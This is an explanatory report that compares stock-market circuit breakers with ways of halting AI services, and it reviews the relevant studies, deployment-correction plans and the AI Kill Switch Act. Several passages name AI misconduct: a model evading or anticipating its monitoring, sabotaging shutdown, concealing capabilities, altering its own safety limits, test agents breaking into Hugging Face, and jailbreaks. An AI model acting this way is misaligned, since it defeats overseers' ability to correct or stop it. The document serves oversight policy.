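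The rule affects volatility more when the pessimists own less, because the price then starts close to the optimists' valuation and has further to fall.

A halt rule also makes a 5 percent fall more likely. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the trigger, grows as the price nears it, and disappears when a halt is nearly certain anyway. A regulator who counted how often the market fell 5 percent in past years would therefore underestimate how often the new rule would stop trading, and might set the trigger too tight. An AI developer who tested a trigger on old usage logs could make the same mistake if users changed their behaviour after learning the rule.

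In the model, a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, so the model is a better guide to China's 7 percent step than to a 15-minute American pause. The model also assumes that the market has no flaws before the halt, so it leaves out the problems described by Greenwald and Stein that a halt could help solve. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds that a halt can lower or raise investors' overall welfare. It stops people from passing risks to others who are more willing to bear them, but it also stops some people from losing money on mistaken beliefs.

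Chen advises regulators to set the trigger according to how much a market normally moves, with a wider band in China than in the United States. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen also suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. This would narrow the gap between the two sides of the theory, since a halt would come only when there was disorder to repair.

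### Testing the assumptions on AI services

The magnet effect depends on people who can see a halt coming, stand to lose from it, and bring it closer by acting before it starts. This description fits stock traders well but often does not fit users of an AI model.

Anyone can check how far the S&P 500 is from the 7 percent fall that would halt trading, but normally only the developer knows what share of requests a safety classifier flags. The US government's order of June 2026 told Anthropic to cut off access immediately. Users can't rush to beat a halt they don't foresee. But suppose a developer announced that it would withdraw a code-testing feature for a week once 2 percent of requests were flagged, and published the current figure of 1.8 percent. Security firms whose legitimate tests often look suspicious would have good reason to run next week's tests today, which could push the figure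 past 2 percent even if there were no attackers.

Subrahmanyam's review suggests that human discretion can weaken the magnet effect. If officials decide when to halt trading, traders can't calculate exactly how close a halt is, and officials can consider more than the price. But investors may fear arbitrary decisions. An AI developer could reasonably publish the kinds of danger that justify a halt, who decides, and how service resumes, while keeping the running count toward a halt private. Users could then plan for a halt but couldn't tell when to rush to use the service before it.

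Losses from a lockout vary far more among AI users than the example's $5 suggests. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinners loses little, while a company that has built its customer service on one model may lose a day's business. But people who stand to lose a lot will rush only if they can do the work early. A trader can sell today the shares they planned to sell tomorrow, and a translator can run a stack of documents tonight, but a hospital can't ask about patients who haven't arrived yet. The users who most need an AI service may therefore be the least able to rush, and a developer would protect them better with an exemption or a fallback model than with advance warning.

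Even when users can rush to use a system before a halt, they may not make the danger worse. In a market, the rush to sell pushes the price down, whereas extra translation jobs load the servers without making a model more capable of helping with an attack. A rush can do harm, though, if a model has started producing faulty code, because people hurrying to finish their projects will accept more of it and check it less carefully. Announcing in advance that a dangerous capability will be shut off also gives anyone who wants to misuse it time to do so.

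The two kinds of halt differ most in whether people can go elsewhere. An American market-wide halt stops sellers on every US stock exchange, but an AI halt may leave rival models open. Stock markets have the same problem when only one exchange stops. Subrahmanyam (2012), in *Harmonized circuit breakers*, notes that the New York Stock Exchange handled only 37 percent of share trading in December 2010, and warns that a disruptive trading program would look for another venue. Traders may also move before a halt that will cover every venue. In his 1994 model, a busy main market and a smaller "satellite" market close together. Some traders switch to the satellite in advance, so prices vary less on the main market and more on the satellite.

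Rival AI models reduce the rush before a halt but also make the halt less effective. A user who can easily switch to another model loses less from a lockout, so she has less reason to rush. If the trader in the example would lose only 80 cents from a lockout, she would never pay $1 to avoid it, even if a halt were certain. But users who want to do harm can switch too. Halting all comparable models together would stop them from switching, but it would also bring back everyone's reason to rush. A joint halt would therefore need more secrecy or speed than a halt by one company, as well as better provision for essential users.

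When a market pause works, it does so by giving buyers time to arrive. A halt to an AI system has no equivalent of those buyers. The people who can help are engineers who find the fault or build a new safeguard, as Anthropic did before it reopened Fable 5 in July 2026. They may need weeks, and nobody can say in advance how many. A short automatic pause could still be useful if it gave a person time to look at the evidence, but resuming on a fixed schedule makes less sense for an AI service than for a market that already has willing buyers.

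Stopping everything can also cut off information. Subrahmanyam argues that a closed market has no current price, which leaves investors less sure what their shares are worth. In the hypothetical hijacking case from *Deployment corrections*, a few customers were still getting strange answers, which showed that the fault remained. A total shutdown would have protected those customers but removed that evidence.

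### Which AI harms behave like a run

A run on limited access fits the theory best. Suppose a developer will stop taking new jobs when 1,000 are waiting, and 800 are waiting now. A customer who had planned to submit a job tomorrow submits it today, so the next customer sees less room and does the same. The queue reaches the limit early even though the total amount of work hasn't changed. Reserving a share of capacity for each customer would remove most of the reason to hurry, because one customer's jobs could no longer take another's place.

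The theory applies only partly to a known deadline. If a developer announces that a model will close on 1 June, the chance of a halt is 100 percent, and users will bring work forward whenever they prefer that to losing access. But their rush can't change the date. Long notice usually helps here because people can spread the extra work over several weeks or move to another model. It would be unwise only if the developer were withdrawing the model because of something harmful people could do with it in the meantime.

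| | Stock market fall | Known deadline | Run on limited access | Model acting on its own | Single attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can those causing the harm see the halt coming? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the limit is public | Only if the model can detect its monitoring | Only with a warning |
| Does a lockout cost them? | Yes | Yes, unless a replacement is ready | Yes | Depends on what the model is pursuing | Yes |
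| Does a rush make things worse? | Yes, and it brings the halt closer | It adds load but can't move the date | Yes, and it brings the limit closer | There is no crowd to rush | It brings the attack forward |
| Can they go elsewhere? | Hardly, in a market-wide halt | Often | Often | Only if the model can run on other machines | Often |
| What does a pause bring? | Buyers | Little | Time to add capacity | Time to investigate | Time to repair the weakness |

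The theory applies poorly to a model that starts taking harmful actions on its own, because the harm doesn't come from a crowd of people trying to get out first. Subrahmanyam made a similar point in 2012 about the trading program behind the 2010 flash crash. Nobody expected it, so nobody could have sold early in fear of the halt it might cause. He found the usual drawbacks of a halt hard to take seriously in such a case, because the aim was to prevent trades at absurd prices. The magnet effect therefore gives no reason to delay halting such a model. A model that could predict its own shutdown might act sooner, but that would be one system responding to its monitoring, and theories about anxious traders offer little help in preventing it.

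Subrahmanyam warned that investors who rely on a halt may become complacent and stop watching their own systems. An AI developer with an automatic trigger could likewise easily pay less attention to problems the trigger doesn't measure.

Warning a single attacker about a halt helps him, and there is no crowd to calm, so the developer should cut off his access without notice and use the halt to fix whatever he was exploiting. Whether that prevents the attack depends mostly on whether he can get the same help from another model.

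## Whether market halts calmed or worsened the selling

Market halts have often brought some buyers back, but in the better-controlled studies prices swung more just after reopening than they would have without a halt. People also seem to trade sooner when a halt might close the market for the day. Researchers disagree about much else about halts, because exchanges halt trading only on bad days and nobody can see how the same day would have gone without the halt. In a laboratory, an experimenter can run the same market with and without a halt.

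### Student markets with and without halts

In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (1999), Ackert, Church and Jayaraman ran nine small markets with 72 people, nearly all master's students at Georgia Tech. In each market, eight people called out offers for certificates that paid an uncertain dividend. In three markets, a large price move could end trading for the rest of a three-minute period. In three others, it could pause trading for 30 seconds, and the last three had no halts. Participants earned about $30 each, mostly from trading.

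The experimenters knew a certificate's expected value, so they could measure how far prices strayed from it. Halts made no significant difference to that gap, which depended instead on whether two of the eight traders had better information about the dividend than the rest. When they did, prices were about 21 percent away from the expected value, compared with 6 to 11 percent when all eight had the same information.

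The threat of closure seemed to hurry people, but much of the measured difference comes from how the pace was averaged. The average was 0.043 trades a second where trading could end for the period, and 0.031 in both other kinds of market. This average gives every period equal weight, so one that closed after ten seconds and a single trade counts as 0.1 trades a second and weighs as much as a full three minutes. Dividing the average number of trades by the average time the market was open gives 0.032 a second under closure (2.78 ÷ 88), almost the same as in the other markets.

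Ackert and colleagues still found faster trading under closure when they excluded everything after the first halt in a period, which is a fairer way to compare the two halt rules, so some of the hurry was probably real. Participants' accounts support this. One who faced closure "tried to get that first trade in ASAP", while nobody who faced the 30-second halt reported trading earlier because of it.

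Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (2002) studied false rumours in a second experiment, *Circuit Breakers with Uncertainty about the Presence of Informed Agents*, again with 72 people, nine markets and the same three rules. In each period there was a 50 percent chance that two of the eight traders would learn the exact dividend in advance. The others never found out whether anyone had. A certificate was worth $5 on average, so when nobody had inside information, nothing justified a different price. But a trader who saw somebody pay $5.75 might think the buyer had inside information and offer $6.

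The 30-second halts made such chains worse. In the later periods without inside information, 52 percent of trades under these halts took place at least 10 percent away from $5, compared with 11 percent under the closure rule and 5 percent with no halts. Halts occurred in nine of the periods without inside information, and in seven of those the price then stayed near the level that had set off the halt or moved further from $5. Ackert and colleagues suggest that the pause gave traders time to dwell on meaningless signals and convince themselves that others knew more. They found no rush to trade in these periods.

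The 52 percent figure comes from only 12 four-minute periods, played by three groups of eight. Once a group comes to share a mistaken belief, all its trades are affected, so the hundreds of dollars traded are weaker evidence than they seem. Across all the periods without inside information, early and late, the difference between the three rules was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

Neither experiment tested the main argument for halts. Trading resumed without an auction to gather orders, and no new buyers could arrive because the same eight people were in the room throughout. Nobody had a broker demanding more cash. Halts were also routine. In the first experiment, the closure rule cut the average trading period from 180 seconds to 88, whereas a stock trader can go years without seeing a market-wide halt. The experiments therefore show more about how people respond to the threat of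 a halt, and to waiting through one, than about whether a halt can steady a falling market.

### Two accounts of March 2020

*New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, an announcement by the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that selling pressure eased, returns became steadier and prices carried more information after the four American trading halts of March 2020. The study compared trading before and after each halt in stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. It also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade as a halt approaches. The announcement does not give the size of these changes.

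Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used records of individual trades and quotes in a difference-in-differences comparison. They found that just after trading reopened, the halts made prices swing more and widened the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer will pay and the lowest price a seller will accept. But the halts also increased trading, and in particular brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. Li and Yao concluded that the halts helped to stabilise the market after the initial volatility.

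The two studies can disagree about volatility even if both calculated correctly, because they made different comparisons. The federation compared volatility before and after a halt, while Li and Yao tried to compare it with what would have happened without one. Suppose an index of price swings stands at 60 just before a halt and 40 just after it. The first method would show an improvement of 20 points. But panics also fade by themselves. If the index went from 60 to 30 during similar market falls without a halt, the second method would show that the halt left it 10 points higher than it would otherwise have been. Timing may matter too, since a study that averages over a longer period could easily miss a few bad minutes.

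Li and Yao's method suits the question better, but because every US stock stopped trading, any comparison has to come from other times or other markets, which may have differed for other reasons. The federation represents the exchanges that run the halts, but it did report one unfavorable finding, that traders were more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

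The evidence against a rush is also weaker than it looks, because only the halt on 18 March followed hours of ordinary trading in which a rush could build. The other three came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the exchanges stopped trading after one second. Kodres thought a magnet effect was at work, because prices fell faster as they neared the trigger. But a fall can also speed up because the news is getting worse or buyers are leaving, even if nobody is selling early to beat the halt.

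Kodres also quotes the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market stayed near the 7 percent trigger for most of the rest of the day. The halts may have calmed people, but it is equally possible that the market had already fallen about as far as the day's news justified.

### A near miss and a halt in October 1997

The afternoon of 27 October 1997 is a better test for a rush, because the Dow approached the same trigger twice. At 1:59 pm it came within 6 points of the level that would stop trading, before rising again. At 2:36 it reached that level. *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2000) examined orders in 100 New York stocks during the half-hour before each of these moments, and compared both with an earlier half-hour when the market was busy and falling but still far from the trigger.

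Buyers behaved as the magnet effect predicts. In the nine minutes before both the near miss and the halt, they cancelled unusually large buy orders, which they had not done in the earlier half-hour. The evidence on sellers was less clear. Orders to sell immediately increased near the trigger, but a similar burst had come at about 1:20, and sell orders were larger on average during part of that earlier half-hour than just before the halt. Goldstein and Kavajecz concluded that the pattern was consistent with a magnet effect but hard to distinguish from the ordinary behaviour of a fast-falling market.

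Traders placed far fewer orders during the 30-minute halt than in the 36 minutes before it. Orders to buy at a stated price fell from 3,315 to 720, and orders to sell at a stated price fell from 3,446 to 267. The number of stocks with no such buy orders waiting rose from 4 to 15. Traders may not have known that they could still enter and cancel orders during the halt, but Goldstein and Kavajecz could not check this. If so, the halt failed to attract buyers partly because nobody had announced that orders were still allowed.

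The larger withdrawal came the next day. The gap between the best standing orders to buy and to sell, which had been $0.65 when the halt began, was around $3 for most of Tuesday. Customers barely noticed, because the gap in the exchange's quoted prices widened only from $0.22 to $0.25. People on the trading floor made up the difference, including specialists, the exchange members who were obliged to keep offering to buy and sell. This is relevant to designing a reopening, because it shows that when ordinary participants pulled back, the market kept working thanks to members who had a duty to keep trading.

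All of this evidence comes from one day, and SEC staff did not think that day's decline was severe enough to be a true test of halts.

### Four days in China

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under China's market-halt rule, trading paused when prices fell to the first threshold. Only about six minutes after it resumed, prices hit the threshold that closed the market for the day.

Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second trading in index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. As the index approached a level that would trigger a halt, ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower stayed about the same, but sudden price jumps became more likely. More traders wanted to trade immediately, apparently to get out before a halt, while the supply of orders for them to trade against did not change significantly.

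To check whether any large fall would produce the same pattern, they looked at a period without the rule in which the index moved far enough that the rule would have halted trading. Jumps did not become more likely as the index neared that point. This is better evidence than the speed of the fall alone, because it separates the effect of nearing a halt from the effect of a bad market. But the rule lasted only four trading days, after a crash the previous summer, and investors new to a rule may react differently from those who have traded under it for years.

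The published version of Chen and colleagues' model includes an empirical analysis of American markets. They say it supports the model's predictions, including that price swings and trading both increase near a trigger.

### Pauses in single stocks

Exchanges pause single stocks much more often than whole markets, so comparisons are easier to find. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) studied 195 of the 1,513 five-minute pauses on Nasdaq between June 2010 and June 2014, keeping only those with enough trading before and after. For comparison, they found 1,755 occasions in the 17 months before the pause rule began when one of the same stocks moved more than 5 percent within five minutes and trading continued. They used difference-in-differences to compare how trading changed between the hour before and the hour after in the two groups.

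After a pause, prices swung about twice as much as after a similar price move without a pause, and this lasted for roughly half an hour. Spreads were about 20 percent wider for the next hour, so trading cost more. Prices also swung more in the half-hour before a pause, and trading picked up about 20 minutes before it. Hautsch and Horvath interpreted these increases before a pause as a magnet effect.

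Other results were more favourable. Before a pause, traders kept about 25 percent more shares on offer close to the current price than in the comparison cases, perhaps because they expected the pause to protect them. After the pause, more traders traded against the direction of the price move. More than half of the orders placed during a pause were still in place when trading resumed, which suggests that people used the time to make real decisions. But when a falling price triggered the pause, any recovery during the five minutes tended to disappear once trading restarted.

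The doubling of price swings may be an overestimate. Until 2013 a stock had to move 10 percent to trigger a pause, while the comparison cases had moved only 5 percent or more, so some of the paused stocks may have been in more trouble from the start. Spreads were also about 10 percent wider as early as 45 minutes before a pause, when few traders could have known one was coming, which looks more like a leftover difference between the two groups than an effect of the rule. Even so, the study's design is one of the best available, because it compares the same stocks with and without the chance of a pause.

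The Tel Aviv crash of 20 October 1987 gave researchers a rare chance to compare halted and unhalted stocks on the same day. The exchange held a daily auction for each stock. If a price change of 10 percent was not enough to balance buyers and sellers, the exchange cancelled the orders, marked the price down by 5 percent and stopped trading in that stock until the next day. About a third of stocks still traded.

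Lauterbach and Ben-Zion (1993), in *Panic Behavior and the Performance of Circuit Breakers*, found that the surplus of sell orders in the halted stocks shrank by 57 percent overnight. The lower price could explain 32 percentage points of that reduction, judging by how investors responded to prices on ordinary days. The other 25 might be a benefit of the halt, though Lauterbach and Ben-Zion warned that investors may respond to prices differently in a crash. The halted stocks lost less at first, but the halts had no effect on prices in the longer run.

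The halted stocks differed from the rest to begin with, because the exchange halted those with the most lopsided orders. The next morning, the halted stocks still had a surplus of sell orders about one and a half times their normal imbalance, while the stocks that had traded through the crash had almost no surplus left. At least some of the selling had therefore only been delayed.

A halt can also affect stocks that keep trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a stock may not improve trading in it but does help stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other stocks when the market is falling. Hautsch and Horvath's results partly fit this, because paused stocks moved less closely with the rest of the market afterwards. But this containment has limits, as the trouble in American funds in August 2015 showed.

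### The missing day without a halt

The wider literature is divided, and more studies of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. In their review, Sifat and Mohamad describe the evidence on how markets behave after a halt as mixed but slightly unfavorable to halts. Results on the magnet effect also conflict. Many earlier studies used daily prices, which cannot show what traders did in the last few minutes before a halt was triggered. Most later studies cover single stocks or futures because market-wide halts are rare. Rules also differ between exchanges, so a result from one may not hold at another.

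However much data researchers have, they can't observe how a market would have moved on the same day without the halt, and comparing countries doesn't solve this problem. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion describe two studies of the 1987 crash that used the same 23 national markets. One found that price limits made no significant difference to the fall, while the other found that markets with circuit breakers fell 7 to 9 percent less, depending on the period. The countries differed in so many other ways that the answer depended on which differences the researchers allowed for and which days they counted.

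Researchers have come closer to an answer in several ways, but each has a weakness. The student markets had a true no-halt condition but few people and low stakes. Hautsch and Horvath compared the same stocks under different rules, but in different years. Lauterbach and Ben-Zion compared halted and trading stocks on the same day, but the exchange had halted the stocks in most trouble. Goldstein and Kavajecz used a near miss on the same afternoon, which controls well for the general mood, but they had only one, and a near miss can't show what happens after a halt.

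The student markets also had random halts, which a real exchange is unlikely to impose. When a price moved far enough, an experimenter drew a card to decide whether trading would stop. The chance of a halt was 50 percent after a moderate move and 90 percent after a large one, so trading stopped after some price moves but continued after similar ones.

An AI developer could randomize more easily when it lifts a mild restriction, such as a cap on requests. It could restore full service to a random half of its accounts a day before the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how the cap affected ordinary work and misuse. It would not show whether customers had rushed to use the service before the cap began, because both halves would have had the same warning.

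### Effects before, during and after a halt

| Stage | Effect | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | People trade sooner when a halt could close the market for the day | Student markets; China in 2016 | Moderate |
| Before | People trade sooner when they expect only a short halt | Seen before Nasdaq pauses and, less clearly, in New York in 1997; not seen in student markets or by the World Federation of Exchanges in March 2020 | Weak and conflicting |
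| During | Traders use the time to place new orders | Yes in Nasdaq pauses; hardly at all in New York in 1997 | Moderate for single stocks, weak for whole markets |
| Just after | Prices swing more and trading costs more | Nasdaq pauses; Li and Yao on March 2020 | Fairly strong for single stocks, moderate for whole markets |
| Just after | Some buyers return | Nasdaq pauses; Li and Yao on March 2020 | Moderate |
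| Days later | Prices end up higher than they would have without the halt | No such effect in Tel Aviv in 1987 | Weak, since it rests on one crash |
| Elsewhere in the market | Trouble spreads less to other stocks | London; the opposite happened among American funds in August 2015 | Weak, and depends on how closely the stocks are linked |

### Where halts did better and worse

A halt's severity mattered most through its effect on traders before the halt began. The clearest signs that traders hurried to trade come from markets where they expected to be shut out for the rest of the session, as the theory of the magnet effect suggests. This favours a mild first step with a known end. But a mild halt did not necessarily help. In the second student experiment, the 30-second pause produced worse prices than either closing the market or leaving it alone.

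The success of a halt more likely depended on what people could learn or do while they waited. During a Nasdaq pause, traders could place orders against the price move and be ready for the reopening. In Tel Aviv, the exchange published the imbalance in each stock before the next auction, so buyers could see where they were needed. The students learned nothing new in their 30 seconds, and the New York traders of 1997 may not have known that they could act. Kodres adds that a halt gives clearing houses time to check that their members can pay and to collect more cash from them, a benefit that studies of prices can miss.

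This is a reason for AI developers to tell customers during a partial halt what has stopped, what still works and when the next update will come. A company told only that its coding tool is "temporarily restricted" may assume that the code it received last week is also unsafe and throw away good work. The developer may have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can usually say which past outputs need checking.

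Halts also affected the path of prices more than their final level. In the student markets where some traders had inside information, a halt didn't stop the price from moving towards the right value. That eases the worry about the harm halts do, but it also means we shouldn't expect a halt to undo a real loss.

Reopening was the roughest stage in the studies with the best comparisons. Trading volume after a Nasdaq pause was far higher than after a similar price move without one, and Li and Yao also found heavier trading after the halts of March 2020. Customers of an AI service would probably return in a similar burst, with the jobs they had saved up. A developer that restored everyone at once could overload its servers, and its staff would have the most requests to watch when they knew least about whether the repair had worked. Letting customers back in groups would spread out the load and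 give the developer time to stop again if the first group ran into trouble.

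## What proposals and laws ask AI developers to be able to stop

US stock exchanges must halt trading after a steep fall and take part in tests of the procedure. By contrast, no US law requires AI developers to keep a working means of intervening when a powerful model behaves dangerously, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office for a bill that would create such a requirement. O'Brien and colleagues used the bill's term for partial halts, "deployment corrections", in 2023, and their plan explains what such a law might require in more detail than the bill does.

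### The plan behind the term

O'Brien and colleagues divide deployment corrections into five classes: restrictions on who can use a model, how often they can use it, what it can do and what it can be used for, and shutdown. Each class contains several tools. A developer can cap the number of prompts or the number of applications that run on a model. It can shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once, so that the model loses track of long tasks. It can also stop an agent from setting itself new goals while still letting it answer questions. Shutdown ranges from taking a model off the market to cutting the power, destroying the model, or barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

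A developer can use these tools quickly only if it has prepared them, so O'Brien and colleagues adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity. During preparation, the developer works out how the model could cause a disaster, sets a trigger for each danger, decides who may order a halt, and agrees with customers on what they will use instead. During monitoring, it watches for those triggers and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it contains the harm and then removes the cause. If someone is using the model to design a dangerous virus, closing the account contains the harm, but others could still make the same request until the developer changes the model. During recovery, the developer tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, and decides whether to restore service.

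The plan also deals with people's reluctance to stop something valuable. At Toyota, any production-line worker can pull a cord to pause the line, and at Amazon, customer-support staff can withdraw a product after complaints about defects. A developer whose contracts promise near-constant service would be under pressure to bring back a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend including exceptions for emergencies.

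Two of their invented incidents show how the right halt depends on the kind of harm. An hourly cap on prompts works against the agent swarms because the attackers need many outputs. The company lifts the cap several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding safeguards. In the other incident, somebody leaks a competent rival model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the filters on the company's own model. One answer describes how to make rabies spread through the air. A cap would do little because a single answer is enough. The company takes its model off the market, trains its defences against the leaked one, and restores service after testing the repair.

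In both stories the company acts promptly and against its own financial interest, but O'Brien and colleagues worry that real companies might not. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but few businesses depended on either. Companies may hesitate longer over a model that runs inside many customers' products. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest backing the plan with regulation, industry standards or financial incentives.

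### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. If the bill became law, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules within 90 days requiring large AI companies to be able to take certain actions. The Secretary would only have to consider requiring a second group of measures.

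| Class of restriction | Ability the Act would require | Measures the Secretary would only have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Suspend a risky account or user | Limit user access more generally |
| Frequency of use | None | Slow the model down or give it less computing power |
| Capability | None | Disable or restrict a capability |
| Use | Suspend a risky pattern of use | None |
| Shutdown | Stop the model from running, end user access, or shut the system down | Suspend the system, shut it down, or move services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version |

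Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in its press release that companies would have to be able to throttle a system, meaning slow it down or limit its use. But the bill's text would only require the Secretary to consider throttling, and the Secretary could then reject it. The same is true of moving customers to a backup, which matters most to people who can't safely go without the service. The bill would guarantee the ability to cut off one user or everyone, but few of the steps in between.

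The duty to be able to suspend a "use pattern" could be broad. A pattern might be a kind of request that thousands of accounts make, so the developer would need to be able to restrict particular uses of the model as well as particular users. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the pattern, and the risk could be as minor as a breach of the developer's terms of service. However, the bill requires only the ability to suspend such patterns, and does not require the developer to suspend one whenever the Secretary identifies it.

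The bill also does not require companies to rehearse a halt. The Secretary would have to verify that a halt had worked after ordering one, but a fault in the switch might not be discovered until then. The stock exchanges, by contrast, discovered that their reopening plans did not match while they were preparing for a test.

### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action would have to be proportionate. Any of these would count as an incident:

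- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

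The graduated measures in the right-hand column of the table are triggered earlier, by evidence of a credible risk of such an incident. If the Secretary chose to require them, companies would have to be ready to take mild steps in response to a risk. But the government couldn't order even the mildest step until an incident had happened, so a company that saw the warning signs could lawfully refuse a request to slow down.

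The wait might be shorter than it sounds, because most of the listed incidents involve no damage. On a literal reading, one deployed agent that hid one action from a monitor would be enough. The main limit on the Secretary would then be the proportionality requirement, which the bill does not define.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events of summer 2026, but it might not have applied to either. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill would still not cover an unreleased model if the test were found to have ended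 once the agents got out. A lawyer could argue that it had, because the bill defines red-teaming (looking for flaws by simulated attack) as testing in a controlled environment.

The other event was the June order against Anthropic, which came after someone found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. A bypass like that would clearly count as an incident if it led to 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Before such harm occurred, the government would have to argue that the model was pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. That description doesn't fit well when an attacker has tricked the model into helping.

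A severity scale for such bypasses could fill this gap. Anthropic and several partners proposed one in June 2026 for jailbreaks, methods of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Such ratings could trigger restrictions on an AI system as percentage falls trigger market halts. Jailbreaks can range from one that gives an expert slightly more help with a single task to one that lets anyone who copies it get past every safeguard. A regulator could allow a few weeks to repair a mild jailbreak, require the developer to block the affected capability after a serious one, and reserve total shutdown for one that no narrower measure could contain.

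But a severity rating, unlike a stock index, depends on judgement. A developer facing a costly halt would have a reason to underrate jailbreaks of its own systems, so someone else would need to assign the rating or at least check it.

### Which companies the Act would cover

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

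Read strictly, the revenue test would leave out the newest models, whose dangers people know least about. A model first sold in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so it could not meet the $500 million threshold for that year. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's large models together, but the wording leaves this open.

The $100 million threshold would become harder to reach over time, whereas the fixed stock-market triggers of 1988 became easier to reach. If the price of computing halved, a company could use twice as much of it before the law applied. To prevent this, the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions every year. This depends on the updates being made, and the exchanges long neglected to update the 1988 triggers.

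### Penalties, appeals and the missing way back

A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The larger fine would be ruinous for a company that earned $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from its model would lose more by switching it off than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably be the stronger threat to the biggest companies.

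A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

During a halt, the company would have to keep the model's weights and activity records, which should help investigators find out what went wrong. It would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them.

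Under the bill, a halt order has no expiry date and no set conditions for lifting it. A company can request reconsideration, but only within 48 hours, so a company that repaired its model on the tenth day would have no right to ask the Secretary for a fresh decision. It could only go to court or hope that the Secretary lifted the order. Perez found the same lack of rules for ending a halt in forty existing governance instruments.

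Medical research has a better procedure, which O'Brien and colleagues describe. When a volunteer in a vaccine trial falls ill, the researcher in charge reports it to the company, which informs the regulator and an independent safety board. If the board or the company is worried enough, the trial stops. The board investigates and recommends restarting, staying stopped, or restarting slowly with more tests, and regulators then decide. The process can be slow, but everyone involved knows who has to agree before the trial can resume. AstraZeneca needed the approval of regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 vaccine trials, and an AI developer with customers all over the world might face something similar.

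In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and they could then add a way to return stopped systems to service.

### Powers in Europe and in the American states

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, lets officials stop a model without waiting for an incident. The European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, where it considers this necessary. It can discuss the matter with the provider first and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities have similar powers over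 particular AI systems that present a risk, such as a program for sorting job applications.

The European fine rises with a company's turnover, so it avoids the weakness of a fixed daily amount. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest penalty in the American bill. But the Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose model doesn't ensure that the provider has built the means to do so. If the Commission asked a company to cut off one group of users and the company couldn't identify them, it would face the same choice Anthropic faced in June. The European law requires more of high-risk systems: a human overseer must be able to bring them to a safe stop.

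California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning stopping the training of a model and the operation of every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Developers would have had to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure, but the bill required no milder step. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

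Newsom's objection applies at least as strongly to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also starts at $100 million of computing and adds a revenue test. The cost of training a model is a poor measure of what someone could do with it, especially if a cheap model specialises in biology. A threshold does spare small firms a costly duty, however, and large general-purpose models reach far more people.

California then passed SB 53, a narrower law centred on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). According to an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with oversight, transparency and accountability. In September 2026 the legislators behind those laws asked AI companies to agree among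 themselves to pace the development of more powerful models, with independent verification (Office of Sen. Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

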